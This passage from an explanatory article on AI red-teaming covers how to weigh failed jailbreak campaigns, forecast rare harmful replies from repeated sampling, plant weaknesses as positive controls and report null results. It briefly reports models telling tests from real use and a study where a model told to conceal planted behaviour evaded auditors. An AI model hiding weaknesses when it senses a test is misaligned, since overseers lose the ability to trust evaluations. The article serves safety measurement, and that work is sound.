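|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and selective | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
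| Breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| Beginners | 10% | 1% | 0.14 bits | 48% |

When beginners find nothing, we learn very little, because they would probably have failed against an unsafe system too. Skill makes a null result more informative, but only if it raises the success rate against unsafe systems more than against safe ones. If a team breaks nearly everything because its rules count trivial breaks, stricter judging could help as much as better attackers. If expert testers eventually break every system, as those at the UK AI Security Institute have, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed.

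An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made only one try in this sense. A second try starts over with a different person or a new run of the program, and uses nothing from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to exaggerate a result by counting the 100 messages as 100 tries.

A second red team that finds nothing adds little evidence of safety if it has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe. Half of unsafe systems have a weakness in English, which an English-speaking team finds 90% of the time, and the other half have one in Khmer, which it never finds. Each team also has a 10% chance of breaking a safe system. If one English-speaking team finds nothing, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to 38%. If a second English-speaking team also finds nothing, the chance stays at 38%, though treating the two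 campaigns as independent would give 27%. If the second team instead speaks Khmer, and finds Khmer weaknesses 90% of the time but never English ones, the chance falls to 11%.

### Forecasting from failed attempts

Testers can learn more from a failed attempt by repeating it. A model might refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls that one-in-10,000 chance the request's elicitation probability. The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests usually rises as the set grows. Jones and colleagues found that this rise follows a pattern, which lets them predict the results of a large test from a small one.

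They measure the elicitation probability of each request in a small set, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend the line to forecast larger sets. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one request in *n*. In their model, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor every time *n* grows tenfold. If *Q*(100) is 0.01% and *Q*(1,000) is 0.1%, −ln *Q* has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives a forecast of 0.56% for 10,000 requests, and doing so once more gives 2.1% for 100,000.

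To test the method, they had a version of Claude without the usual safeguards write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. The targets were Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

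Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but much narrower than measuring whether the model would give useful help. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would produce the keyword more than half the time.

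They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all the requests, which can be high even if no single request is very risky.

### A cheap attacker or a strong one?

Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between two automated attackers, the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assumed that a request written by Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much as one written by Haiku. After seeing 100 to 1,000 requests from each model, they predicted which would find the riskiest request if given the whole budget.

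They chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' best requests differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet wrote riskier requests and improved faster as it wrote more, but ten times as many requests from Haiku was still the better choice.

A weaker attacker can therefore sometimes make up for its lack of skill by making more attempts. But the test scored only the riskiest request and spent the whole budget on one model, so it can't show whether splitting the budget among several models would have found more kinds of weakness.

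### Newer ways to estimate rare failures

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how many of a fixed set of harmful requests an attacker will get answered after many tries. They assume that the success rates of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and fit it to a small number of tries:

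share answered after *N* tries ≈ 1 − (1 − share answered after *n* tries) × (*n*/*N*)^α

The fitted number α is small if many requests hardly ever succeed. If an attacker gets 60% of requests answered in 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 84%. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attackers can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th, so a short test could lead an organiser to choose the wrong one.

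In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a harmful reply to a single request. They make a less safe version of the model, collect its harmful replies, and correct for how much more likely that version was to give them. A reply that is 1,000 times as likely from the less safe version counts as one-thousandth of a harmful reply. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use the same correction but train the altered model to produce the rare event more often.

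*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates in stages how often a model produces excessively long or repetitive output, using only the model's replies. If 10% of prompts produce replies above one length, and 10% of those produce replies above a greater length, the chance of reaching the greater length is 1%. Each stage generates new prompts from the ones that have produced the worst replies so far, so the method can reach rare events with few tries.

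| Method | What it predicts | Reported performance | Inputs it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Share of requests answered after 1,000 tries each | Average error of 1.66 percentage points from 100 tries, against 12.04 for a simple baseline | The same kind of requests, with the same attacker, target and judge |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance of a harmful reply to one request | Matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies | One fixed request |
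| Yang and colleagues | Chance of an event as rare as one in a billion | On GPT-2, typically within a factor of 16 in 95% of runs, for events rarer than one in ten million | One fixed input |
| Eshra and colleagues | Chance of very long or repetitive output | Needed as few as 200 replies | Artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary |

Angell's and Yang's methods require access to the model's parameters, which outside testers seldom have. Yang and colleagues also worked with small models and harmless events, such as a certain word appearing, because they could calculate the true probabilities of those events. Eshra and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warn that their results don't measure how often failures happen in real use.

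Angell and colleagues also sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 3.1 8B. They got harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they generated one reply to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they generated 10,000 replies to each.

### From ordinary users to determined attackers

A developer has far more data on ordinary users than on skilled attackers, so it would be convenient if a model's behavior with ordinary users predicted its behavior under skilled attack. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent, ordinary ChatGPT conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

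When the rate of some kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's tests with prompts that had caused trouble before predicted it only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Results from deliberately difficult prompts evidently don't carry over well to ordinary use.

Forecasts based on ordinary use may not hold for attackers. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it, but an attacker who learns what triggers the failure can cause it at will.

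Even rewording a request without trying to make it more effective can greatly change the risk of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in this way, 25 times each. The chance of a harmful reply often shifted by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%. They could predict the highest risks among a new set of rewordings, but they had split the rewordings at random, so the new set probably included other versions of the same requests. An attacker who searches for the most effective wording would have a further advantage.

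Nasr and colleagues provide the best evidence that such forecasts fail against determined attackers. Their adaptive program broke defences that looked strong against replayed attacks. Jones and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who adapt, and the other methods assume a fixed request, a fixed attacker or a fixed way of generating prompts.

Standard safety tests may not represent ordinary users or real attackers well. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. That could be acceptable if the test prompts resembled real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more important than expanding the existing tests.

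A company that already simulates ordinary use and runs bug bounties could test directly whether the harms it expects to be rare are also hard for attackers to produce. It would publish its forecast for each kind of harm before a bounty, run the bounty on the same version of the model, and compare the results with the forecast.

### Could the team find a weakness that was there?

To interpret a null result, a developer has to know how often the team succeeds against an unsafe system. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but rarely report how well their red teams do against them. A developer could also plant weaknesses in a copy of the system, or restore ones it has already fixed, without telling the team.

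If a red team misses most of the weaknesses planted to test it, its failure to find any others is weak evidence that none exist. If it finds ten out of ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of similar weaknesses, at 95% confidence. The planted weaknesses also need to resemble real ones, as the planted faults in the railway experiment did, and to vary enough to show which kinds the team misses.

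Measuring both success rates in Kaur's formula would take many campaigns. Suppose nine of ten teams succeed against a system with a planted weakness and one of ten succeeds against a repaired version. The best estimates are 90% and 10%, but the 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to nearly 100% and from almost zero to about 45%. A failed campaign could provide anywhere from 0.3 bits of evidence to more than eight.

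The target may also behave differently during a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the tests in every category and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test might hide a weakness it would show in real use. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026), auditors were worse at finding planted behaviour when the model had instructions to conceal it. A team's success at finding unconcealed weaknesses may therefore overstate its ability to find concealed ones.

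### How to report a null result

When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Kaur proposes a 22-entry form for AI red teams, which includes what counts as one try, the number of tries and failures, and the success rates against safe and unsafe systems. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and tries. Developers can also easily count the wrong thing. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for instance, listed problems with four of 328 prompts, but the company had collected five replies to each, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

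The form has no entries for the attackers' skills, languages or pay, though these can matter as much as the number of tries. People paid by the hour may keep searching after a week without success, whereas people competing for a prize may leave once they think nobody can win it. The invented report below includes these details.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who searched | Three separate teams, each with three experienced red teamers and a biologist, all working in English |
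| Time | 200 hours per team over three weeks |
| Access | The release version with every safeguard on; testers saw replies but not classifier scores |
| Pay | $100 an hour, plus $10,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Goals and judging | Ten questions about biological weapons; two outside specialists checked the answers |
| Planted weaknesses | Each team found the same five of six and missed the one in Khmer |
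| What nobody tested | Other languages, images and conversations of more than 50 messages |
| Result | No team found a universal jailbreak |

A red team can easily forget to list what nobody tested. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that automated tools for finding software flaws can skip code without their reports showing it, and recommends marking such code "not analyzed". A red team could likewise mark the goals that its testers never attempted or its judges couldn't assess.

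The example supports only a modest claim because the teams made only three independent tries, even though they spent 600 hours and may have sent tens of thousands of messages. If each similar team has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on that chance after three failures is 63%.
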